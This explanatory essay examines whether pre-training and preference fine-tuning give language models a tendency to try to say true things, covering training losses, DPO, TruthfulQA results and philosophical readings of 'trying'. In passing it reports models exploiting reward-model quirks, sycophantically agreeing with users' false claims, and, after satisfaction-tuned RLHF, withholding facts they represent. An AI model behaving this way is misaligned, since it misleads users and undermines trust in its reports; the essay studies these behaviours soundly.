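# Whether fine-tuning makes language models try to say true things

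## How fine-tuning changes a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Developers build today's chatbots in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, a much smaller round of further training, the model learns from examples of how it ought to respond. The pre-training text mixes true and false statements, and nothing in it marks which is which. Much of the fine-tuning data labels answers as desired or undesired, and the desired answers may be true more often. Whether fine-tuning gives a model a tendency that deserves to be called "trying to say true things" is an open question. Part of the question is philosophical, since "trying" needs a definition before we can apply it to a machine. The rest depends on what each stage of training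 rewards.

### Pre-training

Language models handle text as tokens, units about the size of a word or a piece of one. During pre-training, the model receives the start of a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) classes this as self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the text itself. No human has to label anything, so pre-training can use very large amounts of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A model that has had only pre-training is called a base model.

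At each step the model receives a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. As a made-up example, suppose that 70% of the passages that discuss knuckle cracking deny that it causes arthritis, and 30% repeat the myth that it does. A model that splits its probability 70 to 30 has an average loss of 0.611. A model that puts 99% on the true answer has an average loss of 1.389, because its loss is large each time the myth comes up. A model therefore gets the lowest loss by repeating the myth as often as the corpus does. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mentions that the pre-trained version of GPT-3 did sometimes claim that frequent knuckle cracking can lead to arthritis.

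The same arithmetic covers novels, advertisements, honest mistakes and deliberate lies. In practice a base model does better than a flat 70 to 30 because the surrounding text carries clues. It can lower its loss by shifting probability towards the true answer after the opening of a medical review, and away from it after the opening of a folk-remedy forum post. Early evidence of this came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) reports that the models of the time mostly gave the wrong answers, and that large models did so more often than small ones. It suggests that models trained on mixed text may never learn to tell true from false, or that they may learn to but produce the truth only where the text suggests an author who means to inform.

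Pre-training can penalize a model even when its answer is correct. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that nearly always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is correct, but the model has a very high loss whenever the corpus words it differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, has a lower loss.

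*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that the pre-training objective leads to errors even when every sentence in the data is true. The simplest case is a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model of the text, and pre-training only rewards modelling the text.

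### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. CSET gives the example of GPT-3 completing "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though the question came from an exam paper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives another example. Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, correctly named George W. Bush as the American president in 2006, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. A fine-tuned model gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

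Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first step from one behaviour to the other. Developers collect prompts, each with a good answer, and train the model to predict the answers. The loss is the same as in pre-training, except that it covers only the tokens of the answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using about 13,000 prompts and a team of 40 contractors. The result, InstructGPT, set the pattern for later chatbots. Datasets have since grown, and other models now write most of them. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the supervised stage for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models.

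Supervised fine-tuning teaches format and the basics of following instructions. It also narrows what the model imitates from everything on the web to a curated set of replies, but the model is still imitating. As CSET points out, the standard methods give developers no way to train a model away from especially bad outputs, and the model learns any mistake that the people writing the examples often make.

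### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference fine-tuning supplies the negative examples. Its raw material is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. A person may do the marking, or another model, and sometimes the mark simply follows from where the answers came from. In the Olmo 3 data, Lambert explains, the better answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. (How often the better answer is also the true one is a separate matter.)

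The classic way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For scores of 2 and 1, this probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded judgements as closely as possible.

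The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting point. Without it, the language model tends to produce answers that score well by exploiting quirks of the reward model but aren't good.

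Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on 31,000. Their labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so something in the procedure pushed towards accuracy. But the training signal was human approval, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

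### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, is now common, and its loss fits on one line. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The logarithm of their ratio shows how far training has moved an answer:

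$$\Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. This is the reward-model formula with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the score, so the language model acts as its own reward model.

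With $\beta = 1$, some values are:

| State of the pair | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Difference | Loss | Weight of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Both down, rejected further | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Wrong way round | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

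At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the preferred answer's log-ratio then rises by 0.5, making that answer about 1.65 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer's falls by 0.5, making it about 0.61 times as likely. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731, and the loss drops to 0.313. The last column is a factor in the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

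The third row has the same loss as the second because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The preferred answer has nevertheless become less likely, at about 0.37 times its old probability. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further. Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the two answers lose must go to other answers, which no judge compared. Researchers have suggested that this makes behaviour outside the training data more likely. Lambert thinks nobody yet knows how much it matters.

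### Automatically checked answers

For some questions, a program can judge the model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human comparisons with checks such as an exact match against a known answer in mathematics or a set of pass-or-fail tests for computer code. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a script extracts the final number from the model's reply, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77. The model tries each problem many times, training makes the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

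The method became popular with OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and it now takes a growing share of the computing that developers use after pre-training. Lambert estimates that everything after pre-training took only about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues report that base-model training took about 47 days and all the fine-tuning stages took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

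Checking answers with a script gives the fine-tuning signal closest to truth, since a wrong answer gets no reward however pleasant it sounds. But a script that checks only the final number gives full reward to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. And there is usually no script that can check a biography, medical advice or a summary of a political dispute. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning therefore mixes checkable problems with general chat, which has no single right answer.

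### Truthful, honest and other terms

A *truthful* model is one whose statements tend to be true. For example, it says no when asked whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis. An *honest* model is one whose statements match what it represents as true, even when it is mistaken. A model that has learned the wrong year for a battle and gives that year when asked is honest on that point but not truthful. A model can also represent the facts correctly and not report them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found this pattern in a model after RLHF that tuned it for users' immediate satisfaction. Researchers use these terms loosely. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, take "honest" to mean not fabricating information or misleading the user, which covers some of both truthfulness and honesty.

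A *hallucination* is a false or unfounded statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but he was born in the autumn. The right response would have been to *abstain*, which means to answer "I don't know" or otherwise decline to make a claim. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. For example, a model may correctly say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then apologise and agree when the user insists that it is Sydney.

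### Text with no wrong answers in it

Pre-training treats every passage in the corpus as an example to imitate, so it raises the probability of false sentences in the same way as true ones. Other sentences become less probable only because these become more probable. Developers do choose what goes into the corpus, and the Olmo 3 team took more text from sources that it rated as higher in quality. But when developers leave a page out, the model gets no training signal against what the page says.

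Kalai and colleagues define a classification task, Is-It-Valid, whose examples are half valid statements and half errors, each labeled as such. They show that a base model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would mislabel those examples. The labeled errors are used only in the proof, and neither pre-training nor supervised fine-tuning gives the model anything like them.

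Preference data label each output as better or worse, and training raises the probability of the better outputs relative to the worse ones. Fine-tuning can therefore discourage outputs that imitation would reproduce. Rafailov and colleagues motivate direct preference optimization (DPO) with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They write that developers would like the model to be aware of the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Are language models rational?* that a purely pre-trained model has a single standard of success, matching its data, while human feedback can reward other things, including truthfulness.

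Preference data records which of two responses was preferred, but not why. Developers can build the pairs so that the preference depends only on accuracy. Tian and colleagues had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and checked the individual claims in each one against Wikipedia. They then paired the biographies of each person and marked the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred, which gave up to 45 pairs per person and about 13,000 in all. In ordinary preference data, a judge weighs accuracy together with helpfulness, tone, length and safety, and records a single overall preference.

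## What it means to try to say true things

Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs like the ones Tian and colleagues built, in which the preferred biography is the more accurate one, until the model makes fewer mistakes. Whether the model is now trying to get its biographies right depends on what "trying" means. The word has at least four relevant meanings, and a system can satisfy one of them while failing the rest.

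All four apply only to outputs that present something as fact. A model that writes a detective story on request makes no mistake when its detective never existed. Williams and Bayne (2024) observe in *Chatting with Bots* that people already judge chatbots this way, worrying when a model presents a falsehood as fact but much less when the prompt asked for a short story.

### Four readings of "trying"

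On the *selection* reading, whether a system tries to say true things depends only on its history. It does if some process shaped it by keeping whatever led to true outputs and removing whatever led to false ones. Hearts are for pumping blood in the same sense. They have their form because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood well enough to keep those animals alive.

On the *adjustment* reading, whether a system is trying to say true things depends on what it would do if circumstances were different. Someone trying to catch a train walks faster if she is late and calls a taxi if the bus doesn't come. Likewise, a system trying to say true things will check a doubtful date, drop a claim when the evidence is against it, and look for another way to check when the usual one fails.

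On the *guidance* reading, a system tries to say true things if it has an internal state that represents a claim as true or false, and that state influences whether it makes the claim. The influence must favor claims represented as true, because a liar also consults what he takes to be true and then says something else.

On the *intention* reading, which we normally apply to each other, trying to say something true means intending to tell somebody the truth. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of Bob, who answers Alice's question by telling her that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob understands that a person asked the question and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he answers to give her the fact she wants.

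### A dictionary, a thermometer, a student and a bullshitter

Four simple cases show how far apart these readings are.

| Case | Selection | Adjustment | Guidance | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermometer | Yes | Only if it recalibrates itself | No | No |
| Student guessing in an exam | Yes | Yes | Not on this question | Means to be right, not to inform |
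| Bullshitter | No | Adjusts, but to the audience | No | No |

A dictionary is accurate because editors check its entries and correct the wrong ones. But when a word changes its meaning, the editors do all the adjusting. Hofweber and colleagues use the dictionary to argue against a quick argument that language models have beliefs, which says that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, that anyone who knows something also believes it, and that the model therefore has beliefs. They answer that we can learn about the world from a dictionary although the dictionary knows nothing. We can also learn from tracks in the snow which animals passed by, but the snow doesn't know this. The snow doesn't meet even the selection reading, because nobody keeps or discards snow for its accuracy.

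An ordinary thermometer satisfies the selection reading, because the manufacturer calibrates its products and throws out the bad ones. It fails the adjustment reading, because if it shows two degrees too high after it is sold, it will go on doing so. Williams and Bayne quote a thought experiment from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, about a thermometer with a button that users press when the displayed temperature is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It satisfies the adjustment reading, at least for the one kind of error its designers planned for. It still fails the guidance reading, because nothing inside it marks a displayed temperature as true or false and could hold a false one back.

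A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question may pick one anyway. She is trying to be right, since her schooling rewarded right answers and she would change her choice if she remembered something relevant. But she has no state that represents her answer as true, and she isn't trying to inform the examiner, who already knows the right one. Her behaviour also depends on the marking. With four options, one mark for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average and a blank scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses half a mark, a guess scores minus an eighth on average, and she should leave the question blank. Trying to say as many true things as possible is therefore different from trying not to say false ones, and a student who guesses is not trying to avoid falsehoods.

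The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. His bullshitter might be a student bluffing about a book he hasn't read, or a candidate telling voters whatever will please them. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Some of what he says will be true, because true things often sound right. He may even know the facts, but he doesn't base what he says on them. He satisfies none of the four readings although he has beliefs and intentions, while the dictionary satisfies one without having a mind. So a model could have something like beliefs and still be a bullshitter.

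### How truth could become a standard of correctness

The most developed case that fine-tuning makes language models try to say true things comes from Hofweber and colleagues. They begin by distinguishing beliefs, which are supposed to be true, from other states that represent the world. Someone who imagines that she is head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't. If she believes it, her belief is defective, even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen. Hofweber and colleagues then grant, for the sake of argument, that a language model's internal states represent the world, and ask what those states are supposed to achieve.

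A base model is correct when it gives the right probabilities for the next token, and its internal states work correctly when they contribute to those probabilities. This holds even if the model builds a detailed picture of the world to predict text. A false picture that was simpler and predicted the text better would be working correctly. On this account, a base model can represent the world without having beliefs about it.

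Fine-tuning can give a model's internal states another function. When human feedback rewards truthful answers, training favours states partly because they contribute to such answers. Truth then becomes part of the states' standard of correctness, and they can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think developers could also achieve this by connecting the model to the world through a camera or by pre-training it on text selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

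On this account, a base model that contradicts itself may be modelling its data well, since text from the web contradicts itself too. But a model fine-tuned for truthfulness falls short of its own standard when it contradicts itself, because contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

All this assumes that training can give a state a function, as evolution gave the heart its function. Goldstein and Levinstein defend this assumption in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Training keeps the network settings that reduce loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive. The main difference is that mutations are random while training moves the network toward lower loss, but they don't think this matters. They also argue that next-word prediction can itself select for tracking the world, since some grasp of physics helps a model predict a physics textbook. Hofweber and colleagues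 can accept this and still hold that a state which tracks the world only as a means to prediction is not defective merely because it is false.

The argument is weakest on what the feedback rewards. Hofweber and colleagues themselves acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, so the link to truth may be too loose for the model to have beliefs. An example that Goldstein and Levinstein take from the philosophy of mind helps explain the problem. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured those states because they helped toads catch flies. On one well-known account, the states represent small, dark, moving objects and not flies. If raters mostly reward true answers, and true answers mostly sound like a textbook, then by the same reasoning the model's states represent sounding like a textbook. Someone who thinks the toad's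 states represent flies, because flies are what made them useful, would be more willing to say that the model's states represent truth. On either account, the model will favour a false answer in textbook prose, just as the toad will snap at a small dark pellet.

### An aim inherited from the training text

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also think that training can give a model the aim of telling the truth, but they trace the aim mainly to pre-training. They argue that the usual sources of purpose don't fit a language model. It has no ancestors or genes, so it can't get a purpose from evolution as a heart does. It also doesn't get one from its designers, as an orange juicer does, because developers write the training code but don't choose the network settings it produces. But it does have a developmental history, in which settings that score well during training carry over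 into the next round more strongly than settings that score badly. They call it unacceptably anthropocentric to accept that feedback from evolution can create aims but deny that feedback from training can.

Their explanation of why the aim is truth goes through the people who wrote the text:

1. Most writers of the training text meant to say something true (an assumption they make for the sake of argument).
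2. Millions of these separate intentions produced a corpus that is largely true.
3. Training on that corpus produced a model whose output is largely true.
4. The intentions also help to make truth the model's aim, because its history makes it a producer of text that resembles theirs.

They compare this to a child who grows up hearing mostly truthful speech and absorbs the practice.

The step from the training corpus to the aim of saying true things is hard to accept as it stands. In pre-training, a model scores well by matching the text, myths included, so the feedback that is supposed to create the aim doesn't favour truth. The aim would have to come from the writers' intentions, but novelists meant to entertain, advertisers to sell, and some writers to deceive. If intentions pass from writers to models, all of these should pass too. Cappelen and Dever could reply that most writers were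 truthful, but then their argument depends on a majority in the data, and the same majority would give a model many other aims.

Cappelen and Dever also disagree here with Hofweber and colleagues, who count a true corpus only if somebody selected it for being true. Cappelen and Dever concede that nobody intended the corpus as a whole to be true, but they think it is enough that people intended the individual texts to be true. They give the developers' choice of corpus only a minor role.

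A model that developers pre-train on this same corpus and then fine-tune to give false answers also seems to count against their account. If the fine-tuning replaces the aim of truth, their account gives fine-tuning too little attention. If it doesn't, the model still aims at truth while reliably saying false things, which is hard to believe.

### A slightly skewed model of text

Shanahan doubts that either stage of training gives a model a relation to truth. A good model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". It gives "the Shire" as the place Frodo Baggins went back to, and it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second is a fact about a novel, and the third hardly involves a fact at all, but in each case the model does the same thing, producing likely next words. Shanahan accepts that the model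 contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but denies that it has a notion of truth or falsehood.

Shanahan thinks that fine-tuning barely changes this picture. His example is an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. A base model might be equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. If raters prefer politically neutral answers, a model fine-tuned on their preferences will say something like "a well-known politician". In his view, we used to ask the model which words were likely to come next, and now we ask which of the words raters would approve of are likely to come next.

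He supports this with an equivalence. A fine-tuned model is like a base model trained on a larger corpus, with enough rater-approved text added to outweigh the rest. Conversely, an astronomical number of raters could in principle turn random strings into an ordinary language model by approving anything that looked slightly more like language. He concludes that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it.

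This is the main disagreement between him and the philosophers who appeal to function. They think the training process determines what a model's states are for, so two models with the same outputs could differ in whether they aim at truth, just as two identical lists of facts could differ in whether anybody had checked them. Hofweber and colleagues could accept his equivalence, since they allow that a base model trained on text chosen for its truth might have beliefs. It is no objection to their view if people chose the added text because it was true. But if people chose the text because it was inoffensive, as with Boris Frump, truth never became part of the standard.

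Shanahan writes that talk of belief would be less of a problem if a system could change its beliefs in the light of evidence from the world, which is close to the adjustment reading. He imagines a program that forms hypotheses about an image, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then fine-tunes its language model not to make the statements that turned out false. He was writing in 2022 and early 2023, mostly about simple question-answering systems. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how coding agents now break a task into parts, write code, run tests and try again when a plan fails. A failed test is evidence from outside the model. By Shanahan's distinction between a bare model and the system around it, these agents come much closer to the adjustment reading, at least where a test exists.

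Goldstein and Levinstein still leave open whether such systems have desires. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, each session typically starts afresh, and small changes in wording can change what a model does. This instability makes it hard to say that the model has one goal that it pursues by different means. One reply they consider is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. If its goal is to please the user, the model is trying to do something, but it isn't trying to say true things.

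Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that models lack a notion of truth. On the deflationary theory, which they describe as perhaps the dominant one among specialists, a speaker can have the concept just by accepting claims such as "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", and ChatGPT can do that. When they asked ChatGPT whether it tries to give true answers, it replied that it always does. That reply is weak evidence, since developers can train a model to say this regardless of its aims. Having the concept of truth also doesn't show that models try to say true things, because bullshitters have the concept too.

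### Indifference and plausibility

Several philosophers go further than Shanahan and say that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say anything true, and if it does have intentions, they must fit what its makers designed it for, which is producing convincing text. Either way, they conclude, it is indifferent to truth. It may be right more often than chance, because people write true sentences more often than false ones, but good bullshit also contains some truth.

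The argument that ChatGPT is a bullshitter whether or not it has intentions isn't decisive for a fine-tuned model. Having no intention to tell the truth isn't enough to make something a bullshitter, since a rock has none either. Defenders of the argument reply that a chatbot, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like somebody's claims. That is true, but it doesn't show what shaped the text. If ChatGPT does have intentions, the argument depends on what its makers trained it for. "Convincing text" is a fair description of the target in pre-training but a poor one of the target in training on fact-checked biographies. Defenders could say that ordinary preference data rewards whatever raters find convincing, which would make a model more of a bullshitter. That is a serious worry where raters can't check the answer, and researchers have since built an index to measure this kind of indifference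 to truth. The worry doesn't apply when a script gives a reward only for the correct sum of the primes below 20.

Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models need not bullshit if they have appropriate guardrails. In Fisher's view, whether a model bullshits depends on how it is made, just as some people bullshit and others don't. Fisher also notes that philosophers define bullshit in different ways, and that one definition is speaking without adequate evidence. By that definition, DeepSeek-V3 was bullshitting when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, regardless of what it was trained to do.

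Emma Borg, a philosopher whom Cappelen and Dever quote, makes the objection by arguing that the norm governing the outputs of models like ChatGPT is "plausibility not truth". She points out that these models produce plausible falsehoods alongside truths, then support the falsehoods with fabricated evidence. She accepts that the outputs are meaningful but would not count them as assertions.

Cappelen and Dever answer that people are also irrational and biased and produce plenty of bullshit, yet most theorists still think people aim at truth. This shows that a system can make many errors, even odd ones, and still aim at truth. But the errors can still be evidence about what it aims at. A person who invents a reference to support a claim is, at that moment, trying to look right. Questions whose plausible answer is false, such as those in TruthfulQA, a test built from popular misconceptions,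 can help distinguish a system governed by truth from one governed by plausibility. The system governed by plausibility should keep giving the popular answer, while the one governed by truth should stop.

### Whether a model can assert anything

Butlin and Viebahn ask whether an AI system can make assertions, that is, put claims forward as true in the way that people do. They set two requirements. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents that deal with the system must be able to sanction it. Base models don't meet the first requirement, because their outputs only need to be probable. Models fine-tuned for "correctness", or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what a source supports), may meet it. Butlin and Viebahn are close to Hofweber and colleagues up to this point, but hold that even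 these fine-tuned models can't make assertions, because nobody can sanction them.

They require sanctions because they see assertion as a social practice with rules, and the rules must have some hold on the speaker. Williams and Bayne set out the three conditions:

- Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

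Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots might be sensitive to this, because human judgements of their credibility shape their behaviour in fine-tuning. But Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. They illustrate why this matters with a thermometer that recalibrates itself when users press a button to complain. It still seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

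Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day has not clearly asserted that she went to the zoo, but she is partway to asserting it. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots are capable of it. Chatbots can defend and explain their claims, retract them when challenged, and switch between stating facts and telling stories. The thermometer can do none of this, and they say that if it could, it would be less obvious that it falls short of assertion. Their evidence about intentions is weaker. They cite experiments in which researchers found internal states that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or stop the task by changing those states. This resembles one part of what an intention does, but it is much less than Bob wanting Alice to know where Burundi is.

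On a stricter view, a model's sentences are not literally true or false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. The paper rejects the objection that deferring to how other people use a word can stand in for the intentions, but Cappelen and Dever rely on a view like the one it rejects. They borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a speaker who is completely wrong about who Gödel was but can still use the name to refer to him. By the same reasoning, a model can talk about Paris because its words descend from those of people who knew the city. On the stricter view, people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs, so the dispute matters less in practice than it might seem.

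Another option is that the company behind a chatbot makes the assertions. Williams and Bayne discuss a comparison with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks, but the father is responsible for what she says. The comparison could fit a police department that takes responsibility for every fine its system issues. It fits a general chatbot badly, since nobody has endorsed in advance whatever it might say about knuckle cracking. Butlin and Viebahn add that a spokesperson with real freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, so she must be open to sanction herself.

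Whether a model tries to say true things depends on what "say" means. If it means "assert", then a model that nobody can sanction isn't trying to say true things, however accurate its training makes it. If saying true things only means producing true sentences, then the descriptive function that Butlin and Viebahn allow is a large part of what trying requires.

### An argument in five premises

Current evidence gives little support to the intention reading. Researchers can test the other three, and together they suggest the following argument that fine-tuned models try to say true things:

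1. Fine-tuning marks true answers as desired and false answers as undesired.
2. The model can represent the difference between true answers and false ones.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model that difference, and not a proxy for it. A proxy is a feature that goes with truth in the training data but is not truth, such as a confident tone.
4. The model applies the difference out of distribution, which means to questions unlike the ones it was trained on.
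5. A system of which premises 1 to 4 hold is trying to say true things.

Premise 1 is the claim that this selection occurs. If the bullshit argument is right, the premise is false, because training marks convincing answers as desired. Cappelen and Dever don't need the premise, because they think pre-training has already created the aim.

The dictionary and the thermometer fail premise 2 because neither contains anything that distinguishes true claims from false ones. Shanahan says that at least a bare model fails it too, because its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Researchers can look for evidence for or against this claim by examining those mechanisms.

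Borg's objection and the toad both bear on premise 3. If that premise is false, the model may still be trying to do something else, such as sound confident or agree with its raters, and its answers will be true only when that aim happens to lead to the truth. Premise 4 separates a general tendency from a habit that covers only familiar questions. It must require the model to use the difference between true and false to favour the true answer, because a skilled liar also tracks that difference in new situations.

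Premise 5 is the philosophical one, and no experiment can establish it. Anyone who thinks trying requires caring, or saying requires asserting, will reject it even if the other four hold. In its favour, premises 1 to 4 exclude the right cases, including the self-recalibrating thermometer and the bullshitter. They also cover the main reason for asking the question, which is to find out whether a model will favour true answers where nobody has checked them.

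The first four premises can also hold for one subject and fail for another. A model may satisfy all of them for school arithmetic, where a script checks every answer, but fail premise 1 for medical questions if the raters prefer the more reassuring reply.

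## How cleanly training data separate true answers from false ones

Premise 1 is that fine-tuning marks true answers as desired and false answers as undesired. No developer has a list of the true answers to everything people might ask a chatbot, so developers have to mark answers in other ways. A person may compare two answers, a program may check an answer against a reference text, or a scoring rule may add points for right answers and subtract points for wrong ones.

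### Human comparison

Raters who know the subject will usually mark down a false answer, but raters often don't know the subject, and checking is slow. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one model-written biography of a well-known person, and that checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. A rater who spends a minute on each comparison has to judge partly by how the answers read. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. An answer that leaves out a justified doubt can therefore be rated above one that includes it.

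Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured how fine-tuning on general preference data affects truthfulness. They trained Llama-7B and three open Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on about 100,000 preference pairs from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. They first fine-tuned each base model on the preferred answers alone. Starting from that model, they then ran direct preference optimisation and, separately, reinforcement learning with a reward model. At each stage they tested the models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test built from popular misconceptions, with 817 questions and four or five options each.

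Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods. This is apparently a relative fall, so a model that had 40% of the answers right would drop to 30%. The same training made the models better at recognising morally wrong actions. They failed to recognise 56.8% of the wrong actions in a test set before training, and 38.3% or 40.3% after it, depending on the method. So the training did teach the models something the raters cared about, and the data carried a much clearer signal about harm than about truth.

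Most of the fall in accuracy came from the supervised step, which uses only the preferred answers, so pairs in which a false answer beat a true one can't be the main cause. The preferred answers, which a language model had written, were probably not especially good material for learning the truth. The models were also small by today's standards, and TruthfulQA covers only one kind of error. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models made things up about half as often after training on human feedback, but this was on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. Raters can check an answer against a text in front of them much more easily than they can check a claim about arthritis.

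The preferences themselves are also noisy. The reward model Li and colleagues used agreed with the human choice on 69% of held-out pairs, where chance would give 50%.

### Automatic fact-checking

Tian and colleagues built their biography pairs with a program instead of human raters. GPT-3.5 first splits each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, then checks whether the person's Wikipedia article supports each claim.

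They also tried a way to score claims without a reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a base model answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. A vague question can lower the score even if the model would answer a clearer one consistently. For example, if the question is "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might answer "basketball" half the time because the question doesn't mention an instrument.

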